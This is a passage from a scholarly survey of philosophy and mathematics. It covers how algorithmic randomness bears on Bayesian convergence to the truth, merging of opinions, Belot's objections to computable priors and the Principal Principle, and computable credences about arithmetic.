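An agent can also estimate scores. In *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth*, Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando prove that, for any computable prior, the agent's estimates of all Schnorr scores converge to their true, finite values if and only if the stream is Schnorr random.

The equal pairs show why the estimates fail on other streams. After n equal pairs and no unequal one, an agent who thinks the coin is fair expects a final score of n + 1. If the pairs are always equal, its estimate grows without limit. The estimate also grows without limit for any other test that a stream fails, because the score is infinite. For any number N, some finite beginning of the stream guarantees a score above N, and the estimate stays above N from then on. The harder half of the proof shows that, on the random streams,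 the estimates always converge. On these streams the agent's credence also tends to the truth for any event that a program can verify from finite data, provided the event's probability is computable.

Estimates of Martin-Löf scores converge only under a stronger kind of randomness. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando prove their result for Martin-Löf scores that also have a finite average when raised to some fixed power above 1, such as the square. The estimates of all these scores converge along a stream exactly when the stream is density random. A stream is density random if it is Martin-Löf random and the agent's credence tends to the truth for every event that a program can verify from finite data, even when no program can compute the event's probability.

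Martin-Löf randomness does not by itself guarantee convergence to the truth. Let p be the probability that a suitable universal machine eventually stops when fed fair coin tosses, and let ω be the stream of p's binary digits. This stream is Martin-Löf random for the fair coin, and a program can approximate p from below. Suppose an agent who thinks its data come from a fair coin observes ω and considers the hypothesis that the data are the binary digits of a number smaller than p. The hypothesis is false, so the agent's credence in it should tend to 0. But after n bits, that credence is the number whose binary digits are the remaining digits of ω, which is at least 1/2 whenever the next digit is 1. This happens infinitely often, so the credence does not tend to 0.

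Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando also define a class of scores between the two, whose estimates all converge along the "maximal Doob random" streams. Every Martin-Löf random stream is maximal Doob random, and every maximal Doob random stream is Schnorr random, but it is not known whether either converse holds.

The result about Schnorr scores matters most for agents with limited computing power. If the average score is computable, a program can compute the agent's estimate after any finite string of positive probability. Otherwise, no program can compute even the agent's first estimate, so the convergence theorem describes estimates that a computable agent does not have.

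### Knowing how long to wait

An agent may eventually be right without knowing when to trust its estimates. A rate of convergence gives, for each margin of error, a number of observations after which the estimates stay within that margin. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando prove that for every Schnorr random stream and every Schnorr score, some program computes such a rate by reading the stream.

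The program may have to differ from stream to stream, which limits its use to an agent. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin repeatedly and asks whether, for some n of at least 1, the first n bits are followed by a run of n + 3 zeros. The probability of this is at most 1/8. If one program worked on every random stream, then on a stream where the answer is no, it would read finitely many bits and output a point after which the agent's credence is always below 1/4. But some random stream begins with the same bits and later contains a long enough run of zeros. The program would output the same point for that stream, where the guarantee is false.

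A program can compute a rate of convergence for some random streams without reading the data. It can do this if the stream is "computably dominated", meaning that every function a program can compute from the stream eventually stays below some function computable without it. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando regard this as an optimistic possibility for induction. However, Donald Martin proved that a fair coin produces such a stream with probability 0, so an agent with a fair-coin prior is certain it will not see one. It is not known whether other Schnorr random streams also have computable rates.

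The corresponding result for Martin-Löf scores is negative. For some computable priors, every density random stream has a score whose rate of convergence no program can compute. The proof encodes the halting problem in that rate. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando compare the role of computability here to its role in Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which set limits on deduction.

### Does randomness answer Belot?

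In *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*, Huttegger and colleagues use these results against those who doubt that convergence theorems have much philosophical importance. One of Belot's objections is that the classical theorem assigns failure a probability of 0 but gives little information about when and where it occurs. In their earlier paper, Huttegger and colleagues point out that the streams on which some estimate fails are the non-random ones, so effective tests can identify them as "atypical from the agent's point of view".

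The reply works well for the agent who wonders whether its stream ends in 0s. Relative to its prior, the random streams are those that end in 0s and those that are random for a fair coin. Its credence that the stream ends in 0s tends to 1 on the first kind and to 0 on the second, because runs of 0s in the second kind are always short compared with the data before them. The stream with 1s at positions 1, 10, 100 and so on is computable and has probability 0, so it is not random. The agent is certain of success because it is certain that its data will satisfy the laws its prior implies.

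This explains why the agent is confident but gives no one else a reason to be. An agent who is sure that a coin is fair and observes 010101… will keep giving the next bit a credence of 1/2. The stream is atypical by the agent's own prior, but that does not improve the agent's predictions. Computable agents cannot avoid all such cases. A computable stream is typical, or random, relative to a computable prior only if the prior gives it positive probability, and Putnam's argument shows that every computable prior gives some computable stream probability zero.

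The results also leave the conflict with topology in place. Zaffora Blando proves that if a computable prior gives every finite string positive probability, its Martin-Löf random streams form a meagre set. Someone who accepts Belot's standard of typicality could therefore say that the agent is certain of getting a topologically atypical stream. Computability theory can show where the agent fails, but the objection still depends on whether a rational agent should care about topological typicality.

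### Where success is typical by both standards

In *Pride and Probability*, Zaffora Blando asks how often the two standards conflict. Suppose the prior gives every finite string positive probability. Then the agent's estimates of a continuous quantity, such as a temperature whose binary digits it observes one by one, converge to the truth on every stream. The same is true of any question that a fixed number of observations settles, such as whether the first 20 patients in a trial recovered.

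For slightly harder questions, the agent may fail on some streams, but success is still topologically typical. These include questions that finite data can verify if the answer is yes, questions that finite data can refute if the answer is no, and questions that some method can decide in the limit. For example, an agent who thinks a coin is fair is certain that a 1 will eventually appear, which is false only on the stream 000….

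The conflict begins at the next level of complexity, which includes the question of whether a stream ends in 0s. At this level and every finite level above it, for any computable prior of this kind, there is some question that an agent with that prior answers correctly only on a meagre set of streams. One example is whether the stream is Martin-Löf random relative to the agent's own prior. The agent is certain that the stream is random, and no finite data will change its mind, so it is right only on the random streams, which form a meagre set.

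Zaffora Blando also identifies a class of streams, called "1-generic", on which an agent's credence converges to the truth about every event that a program can verify or refute from finite data. A stream is 1-generic if, for every event that a program can verify from finite data, either the event occurs or some finite beginning of the stream rules it out. These streams are topologically typical, but they disobey the law of large numbers, so they are not random for a fair coin. An agent can therefore answer many questions correctly even on data that are atypical under its prior. Convergence matches randomness exactly only when scores that can be infinite are included.

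This classification supports Huttegger's reply, in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015), that convergence theorems should be understood as concerning learning from a large but finite number of observations. Belot's examples concern features of the stream that no finite evidence approximates. In *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022), Huttegger concedes that standard probability theory cannot adequately represent an agent's position on hypotheses about such features, and proposes a framework with nonstandard probabilities instead.

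### Learning the true parameter

Statisticians often ask whether an agent would learn the truth if a given process generated the data. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and an agent's prior treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The agent is consistent at a bias of 0.3 if, when the true bias is 0.3, its credence becomes concentrated around 0.3 with probability 1. Joseph Doob proved that, under general conditions, a Bayesian is consistent at every value of the unknown parameter except those in a set to which its prior gives probability 0. David Freedman showed that this exception can matter a great deal. If each observation can be any whole number, there are infinitely many unknown chances, and inconsistency is typical in the topological sense.

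Diaconis and Freedman asked for which parameters Bayesian updating is consistent. In *Schnorr Randomness and Effective Bayesian Consistency and Inconsistency*, Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) give an answer based on computability, proving that an agent is computably consistent at every parameter that is Schnorr random relative to its prior. The result requires that the parameter can be recovered from the full data, as a coin's bias can be recovered from the long-run frequency of heads. They also prove a computable version of Freedman's theorem, which implies that computable consistency fails at some computable parameters.

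Randomness is sufficient for success here but not necessary. If all biases are equally likely, 1/2 is not random, because it is computable and has probability 0. But the agent is still consistent at 1/2, because its prior gives positive probability to every interval around 1/2 and different biases produce different long-run frequencies. The negative result is more troubling, because it shows that the agent can fail to learn a computable truth by the computable standard.

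### When two agents come to agree

Two agents can each be certain of reaching the truth and still never agree. Suppose one is sure that a coin is fair and the other is sure that it gives 0 a third of the time. They disagree completely about the long-run proportion of 0s, and no finite amount of data will change that.

An agent with prior ν merges with an agent with prior μ if, with μ-probability 1, the largest difference between their credences in any event tends to 0 as they observe more data. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that this happens if μ is absolutely continuous with respect to ν, meaning that ν gives positive probability to every event that has positive μ-probability. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer later proved the converse, so the condition is both necessary and sufficient for agents who observe a data stream bit by bit.

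For example, the agent with weight 1/4 on a fair coin and 3/4 on the biased one merges with an agent who is sure that the coin is fair. After 100 tosses, 50 of which land 0, the mixed agent's credence in the biased coin has fallen from 0.75 to about 0.008, and the two agents' credences in any event differ by no more than that. The guarantee is one-sided, because the agent who is sure the coin is fair expects the mixed agent to come to agree with it, while the mixed agent starts with a credence of 3/4 that they will end up completely opposed.

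Absolute continuity concerns uncountably many events, and philosophers and economists have questioned whether it is reasonable to assume it of two people's beliefs. In *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*, Zaffora Blando replaces it with agreement about randomness. If two agents have computable priors μ and ν, and every stream that is random relative to μ is also random relative to ν, then ν merges with μ. This is true for all the main notions of randomness except the weakest, which requires only that a stream belong to every event of probability 1 that a program can verify from finite data.

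The argument for Martin-Löf randomness is short. Suppose ν does not merge with μ. Then some event has μ-probability above some c > 0 but ν-probability 0. For every n, there is a finite collection of basic sets with total ν-probability below 1/2ⁿ and total μ-probability above c. A program can find such collections because it can compute both priors on basic sets. The collections can be turned into a Martin-Löf test, so no stream that belongs to infinitely many of them is random relative to ν. But the set of such streams has μ-probability at least c, so some of them are random relative to μ. The agents therefore disagree about which streams are random.

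The result has the advantage of describing the agents' shared assumption in terms of their beliefs. Agents who agree about randomness expect the same statistical laws to hold in their data, even if they disagree about how likely particular events are. The result does not add new cases in which agents merge, since by Kalai and Lehrer's theorem any sufficient condition for merging must imply absolute continuity.

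Computability alone does not ensure such agreement. The two agents who are sure of different biases both have computable priors, but no stream is random relative to both. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) concludes that we can hope for convergence only among agents who share substantive assumptions about the world. It also points out that a subjective Bayesian can accept this, since Savage denied that his theory guaranteed agreement among honest people.

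In weak merging, agents' credences about the near future converge, but their credences about the long run need not. For example, an agent who follows Laplace's rule will predict the tosses of a fair coin almost as well as someone who knows it is fair, since its credence that the next toss will land heads tends to 1/2. But it always gives credence 0 to the hypothesis that the long-run proportion of heads is exactly 1/2. In *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures*, Huttegger and colleagues characterise weak merging in terms of both Schnorr and Martin-Löf randomness. The Martin-Löf characterisation is notable because most computable versions of classical convergence theorems involve Schnorr randomness.

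### Using tests to choose a prior

A person may have definite opinions about which data would be surprising without knowing which prior expresses them. This often happens in statistical problems with infinitely many unknown parameters, where nobody has detailed beliefs about all of them. Lopez-Wild proposes a solution in *Testing for Priors*, using the example of a student testing oddly shaped coins from an unfamiliar country. The student doubts that any fixed bias describes the coins, but would be surprised to see 11111111 or 10101010.

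Lopez-Wild's method has three steps.

1. Write a program that lists increasingly surprising sets of data, with each set contained in the one before. This "sequential test" resembles a Martin-Löf test, but it doesn't start from a prior.
2. Find the compatible priors, which are those that give the nth set a probability of at most 1/2ⁿ.
3. Choose the compatible prior that best expresses one's beliefs, or keep the whole set if one accepts imprecise credences.

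The student could let the nth set contain all streams whose first n + 2 bits are all the same or alternating. Under the fair-coin prior, this set has probability 4/2ⁿ⁺², or 1/2ⁿ, so that prior is compatible. The prior for the coin that gives 0 a third of the time is not compatible, because under it the first set has probability 15/27, which is above 1/2.

But this verdict depends on how many bits the test uses at each stage. If the nth set depended on the first 2n + 3 bits instead, the biased coin would also be compatible, although the test would still single out the same four streams in the limit. Lopez-Wild is right that sequential tests do not require precise credences, but the student has to decide how quickly data become surprising as well as which data do, and this decision is partly a judgement of probability.

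Lopez-Wild proves that a program can eventually reject any computable prior that is incompatible with the test, though it may never be able to confirm that a prior is compatible.

The preprint also contains a theorem that every sequential test has a computable compatible prior, but this is false. The earlier discussion of betting and accuracy used a list of finite strings that no computable stream avoids, though some uncomputable streams do. Consider a test in which every set consists of the streams that begin with a string on this list. A compatible prior must give this set probability 0, which no computable prior can do. The prior constructed in the preprint's proof assigns probability to strings that the test has not yet listed, but some of these strings are dead ends, meaning that the test eventually lists all their continuations. The theorem does hold if a program can decide whether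 a given string is a dead end, as in the coin example.

The third step allows many priors, including unreasonable ones. A prior that is certain of the stream 001001… is compatible with the student's test, because the test never lists that stream, but it would be an absurd choice for someone unsure what the coins will do. Lopez-Wild suggests mixing compatible priors when one cannot choose between them. If a single program computes all the priors in a list and their positive weights, the mixture is computable and merges with each prior on the list. A stream is Martin-Löf random relative to the mixture if and only if it is random relative to at least one of the priors.

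Each prior on the list therefore assigns probability 1 to the mixture coming to agree with it. The original priors need not come to agree with each other, however, and the choice of list still matters. By Putnam's argument, no program can list all the computable priors that are compatible with the student's test. Such a list would include, for each computable stream that begins with 001, a prior certain of that stream. The mixture would then learn all of those streams, which no computable prior can do. The student therefore has to leave out some compatible priors, and needs a reason other than the test for choosing which ones.

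## Deferring to objective chance

Facts about chance may constrain an agent's prior beyond what coherence requires. Someone who is certain that a coin is fair, and knows nothing else about how the next toss will land, should presumably have credence 1/2 in heads. David Lewis called the general norm the Principal Principle. Belot argues in *That Does Not Compute* that no computable prior can satisfy it, given a plausible version of Lewis's account of chance.

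### Lewis's principle

The Principal Principle requires an agent who knows the chance of an event to have a credence in the event equal to that chance. Lewis made an exception for agents with reliable news from the future about whether the event will happen. Other information should make no difference. Seeing a coin land heads in 90% of thousands of tosses would normally make people doubt that it is fair, but anyone who remains certain that it is fair should still have credence 1/2 in heads on the next toss.

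The principle also applies to agents who are unsure of the chances. Belot (2023), in *Unprincipled*, repeats Lewis's example of an agent with credence 0.27 that the chance of heads is 0.5, 0.22 that it is 0.35, and 0.51 that it is 0.8. The agent's credence in heads should be the weighted average of these chances, 0.135 + 0.077 + 0.408 = 0.62. If the coin lands heads, Conditionalization raises the credence that the chance is 0.8 from 0.51 to 0.408/0.62, or about 0.66. Without the principle, nothing would determine how probable heads is given each hypothesis about the chance, so the agent could not use the toss to test those hypotheses.

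### Chances as summaries of events

Lewis was a reductionist about chance. He thought that what happens in a world fully determines the chances in it. The simplest reductionist theory is frequentism, on which the chance of heads is the proportion of tosses that land heads. On Lewis's Best System account, the chances are those given by the scientific theory that best balances simplicity with informativeness about the pattern of events. If heads and tails strictly alternate, the best theory gives heads a chance of 1 or 0 on each toss, although half the tosses land heads. If the proportion of heads is a messy number very close to 1/2, the best theory may be that the coin is fair.

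Belot represents a world by a data stream and a chance law by a probability measure λ, which gives the chance of a 0 after any finite history. A theory of chance assigns a law to each stream, or no law if the world is lawless. The chance hypothesis Λ is the set of all streams to which the theory assigns λ. A prior μ defers to λ if, for every event A,

μ(A | Λ) = λ(A).

Belot uses the name "Chance-Credence Principle" for the requirement to defer to every law of a theory, and regards it as a weak form of Lewis's principle.

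Suppose a theory has only two laws. It assigns the law of a fair coin to streams in which the proportion of 0s tends to 1/2, and the law of a coin that gives 0 a third of the time to streams in which the proportion tends to 1/3. The earlier prior with weight 1/4 on the fair coin and 3/4 on the biased one defers to both laws. Given that the proportion tends to 1/2, its credences are exactly those of someone who knows the coin is fair.

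Even an ideal agent cannot defer to the laws of every theory. The formula is defined only if μ(Λ) is above 0, and no stream has two laws. There can therefore be at most countably many laws, which excludes a frequentism with a separate law for every number between 0 and 1. Replacing A with Λ in the formula shows that each law must also give its own hypothesis probability 1. If a theory meets both conditions, an ideal agent can defer to all its laws by giving each a positive weight in a mixture.

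The Best System account seems to meet the first condition. Scientists can compare theories for simplicity only if they can state them, so Belot argues that every law must have a finite specification. He takes this to mean that every law is a computable measure, and there are only countably many computable measures.

### Belot's three constraints

Belot claims that any plausible Best System account satisfies three constraints:

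1. If a stream has the law λ, it is Martin-Löf random relative to λ.
2. Every computable stream has a law.
3. A stream has the law of a coin with a given computable bias exactly when it is Martin-Löf random relative to that law.

If a stream violated the first constraint, a computable agent who saw enough of it could reject the supposed law at any level of statistical significance. In *Algorithmic Randomness and Probabilistic Laws*, Barrett and Chen (2023) independently propose laws that require every physically possible world to be random in this sense.

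The case for the second constraint is that every computable stream has at least one good candidate for its law, the deterministic law that gives each of its bits chance 1. This law has a finite specification and determines every bit. A simpler law might be better overall, but it would be strange if having no law were better by scientific standards.

The third constraint is more open to doubt. Suppose a stream begins with a hundred 0s and then looks like tosses of a fair coin. A law that guarantees the hundred 0s and treats the remaining bits as fair tosses is more informative than the fair-coin law. Belot replies that the opening looks special only when we have little data. In a random stream, every string of a hundred bits turns up infinitely often, with the frequency the fair-coin law predicts.

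### Why no computable prior can defer to all the laws

The first two constraints are enough to rule out a computable prior. Let S be any computable stream, and λ its law.

1. λ gives S a positive probability. Otherwise a program could use longer and longer beginnings of S to make a Martin-Löf test that S fails, contrary to the first constraint.
2. A prior μ that defers to λ gives Λ positive credence, and its credence in S given Λ is λ's probability for S. Its credence in S is therefore at least μ(Λ) times that probability, which is above 0.
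3. This holds for every computable stream, so μ learns them all. By Putnam's diagonal argument, no computable prior does.

The third constraint leads to the same result without the other two. It requires a separate law for every computable bias, so a prior that defers to all the laws must give each of these coins a positive weight. In *Unprincipled*, Belot uses a theorem of Christopher Porter's to show that no computable prior can do this. If one did, there would be a second computable measure, defined over streams of binary digits that represent possible biases, and the digits of every computable bias would be random relative to it. As in step 1, this measure would have to give each of those streams positive probability. It would therefore learn every computable stream, apart perhaps from a few trivial ones, and Putnam's argument rules this out too.

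### Is the fault in the norm or in the theory of chance?

Lopez-Wild concludes that a norm no program can satisfy is not a norm for real agents. Belot instead counts the result against the theory of chance. If chances are summaries for beings like us to use, he argues, there is "something pathological" about a theory on which no prior is rationally permitted. The proof is compatible with either conclusion, since it shows only that one must give up the theory of chance, the norm of deference, or the assumption that rationality never requires anything uncomputable.

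Belot's choice is reasonable for the Best System account, because Lewis held that human abilities and limitations help to determine which theory is best. It would be less convincing if chances were physical features of coins and atoms, separate from the pattern of events, since there might then be chances that a computable agent cannot learn. Belot leaves such theories aside, though he doubts that they escape the problem.

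Every computable law is usable on its own, since some computable prior defers to it, but no computable prior defers to all of them at once. Lewis's defenders could reply that an agent lives in just one world. But the agent does not know in advance which law its world has, and if its prior leaves out that law, its credences may never converge to the chances. Lewis expected the credences of reasonable people who investigate enough to converge in this way, so the objection is strongest for those who share his expectation.

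### Recognising fewer laws

One solution is to adopt a theory of chance with fewer laws. Belot proves that a computable prior can defer to all the laws of a theory if three conditions hold: a single program computes all the laws, each law gives its own hypothesis probability 1, and at least one law gives every finite string positive probability. For example, a theory could recognise deterministic laws only for streams that eventually repeat, and coin laws only for biases that are fractions. A program can list these laws and mix them with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

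On this theory, a world whose history is the binary digits of π has no law, although a short program generates it. We could add a law for that world, but not for every computable stream. Belot thinks that supporters of the Best System account might welcome a limit on complexity, despite the worry about arbitrariness. The limits on computing time that make infinite families learnable also fit awkwardly with Lewis's account. He seems to judge a theory's simplicity by how briefly it can be stated, which gives no reason to exclude a short program that runs slowly.

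### Finitely additive and infinitesimal credences

Giving up countable additivity does not help. Suppose a finitely additive prior gives a computable stream S positive credence c. Every beginning of S then has credence at least c, because S is one of the streams that start that way. The prior's credences in finite strings extend to a countably additive measure. This measure's credence in S is the limit of the credences in S's beginnings, so it is also at least c. Therefore, if the prior gives every computable stream positive credence, the measure does too. By Putnam's argument, no program can then compute even the prior's credences in finite strings.

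Lewis allowed infinitesimal credences, which are above 0 but smaller than every positive real number. Belot replies that the real-number part of such a prior is finitely additive, so the same considerations apply. This reply is insufficient, because the real part of an infinitesimal is 0. An agent could have the fair-coin prior plus an infinitesimal credence in each computable stream. It would then satisfy the formula for the deterministic laws of those streams, and its credences in finite strings could still have computable real parts. The agent would defer to a deterministic law if told it, but could never learn the law from experience, because no finite amount of data would make its credence in any of these streams more than infinitesimal.

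### Weakening the principle

Some philosophers, including Pettigrew, require an agent to defer to a law only if the agent gives positive prior credence to the hypothesis that the law holds. Belot objects that this requirement is too easy to satisfy. On a frequentist theory, an agent who is certain from the start that a coin is fair would count as deferring to chance, even if 90% of a billion tosses landed heads.

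Ned Hall and Lewis revised the principle for a different reason. In a world with finitely many tosses, the fair-coin law gives some chance to a run of nothing but heads, but if that run occurred, the fair-coin law would not be the best summary. Their New Principle requires credences given Λ to match the law's own probabilities given Λ. Belot's argument still applies, because the law of a computable stream S gives S positive probability, and conditioning on Λ cannot lower that probability, since S belongs to Λ.

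*Unprincipled* also considers principles that require an agent's credences only to approach the chances as data accumulate. One requires the prior to merge with every law, so that its credences in all events converge to the chances. Another requires only weak merging, in which credences about the next bit converge to the chances. Belot applies these principles to five theories. Super-determinism gives every stream its own deterministic law. Frequentism gives a stream the law of a coin whose bias is the limiting proportion of 0s. Each has a computable version, restricted to computable laws. The toy best system gives computable streams deterministic laws, and gives other streams a coin law if the proportion of 0s tends to a computable number.

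| Theory of chance | Can an ideal prior merge with every law? | Can an ideal prior weakly merge? | Can a computable prior merge? | Can a computable prior weakly merge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-determinism | No | No | No | No |
| Computable super-determinism | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Frequentism | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Computable frequentism | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Toy best system | Yes | Yes | No | No |

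For these five theories, the answers about exact deference are the same as those about merging, so replacing deference with merging gains nothing.

Weak merging does help frequentists. Laplace's rule weakly merges with the law of every coin, even if no program can compute the coin's bias. After 300 zeros in 1,000 bits, its credence in another zero is 301/1002, or about 0.3004. Weak merging covers the next million bits, not just the next one. It leaves out events that depend on infinitely many bits, but a reductionist might not mind that.

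Deterministic laws remain a problem, because merging weakly with such a law means learning its stream. Supporters of the Best System account would therefore still have to restrict the deterministic laws to a family that a computable prior can learn. Belot warns that mixing a prior for these laws with Laplace's rule may not work, because mixing can destroy weak merging.

In this case a mixture works if a program lists the deterministic laws and their weights fall fast enough. For example, Laplace's rule can have weight 1/2 and the listed streams weights 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. The mixture learns every listed stream because each has positive weight. If the data come from a coin that can land either way, then with probability 1, for all large enough n, the first n tosses match none of the first n² streams on the list. The remaining streams have a combined weight below 2^(−n²), while Laplace's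 rule gives every string of n bits a probability of at least 1/((n + 1)2ⁿ), which is far larger. The mixture's predictions therefore approach those of Laplace's rule. A supporter of the Best System account who settles for weak merging can keep the law of every coin and restrict only the deterministic laws.

### Chances that depend on the agent

Another response lets the chances depend partly on an agent's credences. According to Barrett and Chen's *Algorithmic Randomness, Exchangeability, and the Principal Principle* (2025), Krzysztof Mierzewski and Zaffora Blando developed this idea in response to Belot. The abstract of a 2025 talk on their joint work at Oxford's Jowett Society describes the approach. If an agent's credences don't depend on the order of the tosses, de Finetti's theorem lets us write them as a mixture over possible biases, which we can treat as the chance hypotheses. Conditional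 on any one of these hypotheses, the agent's credences automatically match the chances, whether or not its prior is computable. More general theorems extend this result to other priors. The abstract concludes that reductionists who accept some subjectivism "needn't be too worried" by Belot's results.

This response saves the formula but weakens what deference requires. An agent with the fair-coin prior recognises only one chance hypothesis, so it defers perfectly and never learns from data. Belot made this complaint about the principle restricted to hypotheses with positive credence. The response will satisfy philosophers who, like de Finetti, doubt that there are chances independent of anyone's beliefs, but Lewis wanted chances that could show an agent's prior to be mistaken.

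Barrett and Chen keep the law independent of the agent and try to derive the Principal Principle. Suppose an agent accepts a law that requires the stream of tosses to be random relative to a fair coin, and the agent's credences given this law don't depend on the order of the tosses. These credences are again a mixture over possible biases. The law entails that the proportion of heads tends to 1/2, so all the weight must be on 1/2, and the agent's credence in heads on any toss is 1/2. An ordinary chance law would only give this convergence probability 1, so the agent would already need a principle connecting chance with credence to become certain of it.

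The derivation explains why an agent should defer to a law it accepts. It does not solve Belot's problem of how an agent with one computable prior could take all the possible laws seriously before knowing which is true.

### Accepting an uncomputable demand

Finally, one could keep both the theory and the norm, and accept that rationality requires an uncomputable prior. Belot finds this no more acceptable than requiring people to solve the halting problem. The demand is slightly less extreme than that, at least for deterministic laws. He cites Leonard Adleman and Manuel Blum's result that learning to predict every computable stream is strictly easier than solving the halting problem, although no program can do either.

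Carr could accept the demand as an ideal that computable agents fall short of. But Lewis's chances are supposed to be useful summaries by human standards, and it would be odd if only agents with superhuman powers could respond to them rationally. Belot suggests a compromise on which one prior is better than another if it weakly merges with all the same laws of a theory and more. Some computable priors would then be more rational than others, even if none were fully rational.

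## Credences about mathematics and the demand for logical omniscience

The computable priors discussed so far assign probabilities to data streams. This raises no logical difficulty, because a program can easily check whether two finite strings of observations are compatible. But scientists also have credences in mathematical statements, and in theories whose consequences take long calculations to work out. No program that assigns credences to all the sentences of arithmetic can satisfy Probabilism.

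### Why Probabilism requires certainty about theorems

If A entails B, then B is true in every possibility where A is true, so an agent's credence in B must be at least as high as its credence in A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, "1 + 1 = 2" entails it, and a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. If the claim is false, the credence must be 0. A perfect Bayesian can therefore never have a credence of 10% in the claim, though most people would find that sensible before doing the calculation.

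Removing uncertainty about mathematics requires no observation of the world. Someone who knows which program a computer is running may be unsure of its output because she hasn't seen the input, or because she hasn't worked out what the program does with it. Conditionalization covers the first case but not the second, where she only needs to think for longer. Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967) discusses a practical absurdity that Leonard Savage noticed: a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π can comply with Bayesian theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize.

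Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, describes a student who has just learned to use truth tables and is testing the formula ((p → q) → p) → p. The formula is true in all four rows of its table, so Probabilism requires the student to be certain of it from the start. But the student is surely not irrational to begin with some doubt and become more confident as each row comes out true. Limiting the student to what can be computed doesn't remove the requirement, because a program can test any formula of this kind. With 50 letters instead of two, the table would have more than 10¹⁵ rows, but a theory that ignores computing time would still require the student to be certain.

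### Putnam's two requirements

Mercier and colleagues start from two requirements that Putnam set for inductive logic, the project of assigning probabilities to the sentences of a formal language. The language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and the probabilities should be accessible to the people who use them. Mercier and colleagues take this to mean that the language must at least include arithmetic, with addition, multiplication and the phrases "for every number" and "for some number", and that the probabilities should ideally be computable.

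In 1982 Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir developed a framework that meets the first requirement. It adds a few empirical terms to the language of arithmetic, which allows sentences such as "every swan with an even number is white". The arithmetical terms keep their usual meaning in every possibility, and only the empirical facts vary. Every truth of arithmetic therefore gets probability 1 and every falsehood gets 0, whether or not anyone can prove or refute it.

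These probabilities are uncomputable, and no formula of arithmetic can even define them. The proof uses a theorem of Alfred Tarski's. If each sentence is assigned a number, formulas about numbers can also describe sentences. Tarski proved that no formula picks out exactly the numbers of the true sentences, because one could use it to construct a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true. If a formula defined Gaifman and Snir's probabilities, "has probability 1" would pick out exactly those numbers. By contrast, arithmetic can define the set of machines that eventually stop, which is also uncomputable, and everything a machine could compute if it had a device for solving the halting problem.

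Gaifman and Snir knew about this problem and proposed calling a prior definable if arithmetic can define its credences in simple empirical sentences, such as "swan 50 is white", and combinations of them using "and", "or" and "not". These credences determine all the others, as the probabilities of finite strings do for a prior on data streams. Mercier and colleagues object that the agent then has no definable credences in the sentences that motivated adding arithmetic. Their objection is fair, and it also applies to computable priors on data streams, which can commit an agent to credences it cannot compute.

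### The step from every instance to "all"

One of Gaifman and Snir's axioms, Gaifman's condition, requires the credence that some number has a property to be the limit, as n grows, of the credence that at least one of the numbers from 0 to n has it. Mercier and colleagues prove that this condition forces an agent to be certain of every truth of arithmetic, even if the other axioms require certainty only about what follows from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers.

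Suppose Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is true. Each instance can be proved by calculation, so for every n, the agent's credence that there is an exception below n is 0. By Gaifman's condition, the credence that there is any exception is also 0. The agent must therefore be certain of the conjecture even if no proof of it exists. Repeating this reasoning covers sentences with more layers of "every" and "some".

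Mercier and colleagues also claim that Gaifman's condition follows from the other axioms if the whole numbers are the only objects under discussion. De Finetti's lottery is a counterexample. Assigning credence 0 to each particular ticket winning and credence 1 to "some ticket wins" satisfies the other axioms, which require only finite additivity, but violates Gaifman's condition. This error doesn't affect their main results, because the argument from Tarski's theorem needs only the axiom that every truth of arithmetic gets probability 1.

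### Credences that are computable in the limit

Mercier and colleagues therefore drop Gaifman's condition and require certainty only about the theorems of Peano arithmetic. They also require credences to obey the addition rule for any two sentences that Peano arithmetic proves incompatible. Kurt Gödel showed that the axioms leave some sentences undecided, and the agent may give these any credences that obey the addition rule.

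Some priors that meet these requirements can be defined in arithmetic. One construction goes through a numbered list of all sentences and accepts each one unless the axioms and the sentences already accepted refute it, in which case it accepts the negation. Accepted sentences get credence 1 and all others get credence 0. Conditionalization can't change credences of 0 and 1, but an agent can learn if its prior is a mixture of two such priors. For example, one could start from the assumption that the first swan is white and the other from the assumption that it is not, with a weight of 1/2 each. Seeing the swan then moves all the weight to the prior that matches its color.

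No program can carry out this construction exactly, because it would have to confirm that a sentence has no refutation. But a program can approximate it. On day n, the program goes through the list, searching only for refutations with at most n steps. Its answer for a sentence may change several times, but it eventually settles on the right one. Logicians call such a prior computable in the limit.

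The guesses have no known margin of error. Suppose the program has accepted a sentence every day for a million days. If the shortest refutation has a million and one steps, the program will reject the sentence tomorrow. The agent never knows how far its current estimate is from the final value, or even whether it is too high or too low. Mercier and colleagues write, "For finite beings like us, a miss here is as good as a mile." They compare this with large-sample statistics, whose guarantees also hold only in the limit. Statisticians can trust those methods on finite data when they know that the error shrinks reasonably fast. There is no such rate here, and the agent is still only estimating its prior, which it needs before it can learn anything from evidence.

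If no program can compute the credences, no program can approximate them all from below either. The credences in a sentence and its negation must add to 1, so a lower bound on one gives an upper bound on the other, and a program that approximated both from below could compute both. Solomonoff's universal prior can be approximated from below without being computable only because it breaks the addition rule.

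### Why no computable prior is certain of every theorem

Mercier and colleagues prove that a prior of this kind can at best be computable in the limit. Suppose a program could compute a prior that obeys the addition rule and is certain of every theorem of Peano arithmetic. A second program could then follow a path of positive probability, as in the earlier proof that some coherent credences have no computable extension. For each sentence in the list, it keeps the sentence or its negation, whichever it first confirms has a positive credence in conjunction with everything kept so far. At least one of the two conjunctions always has a positive credence, because their credences add up to the credence in what the program has already kept, which is positive.

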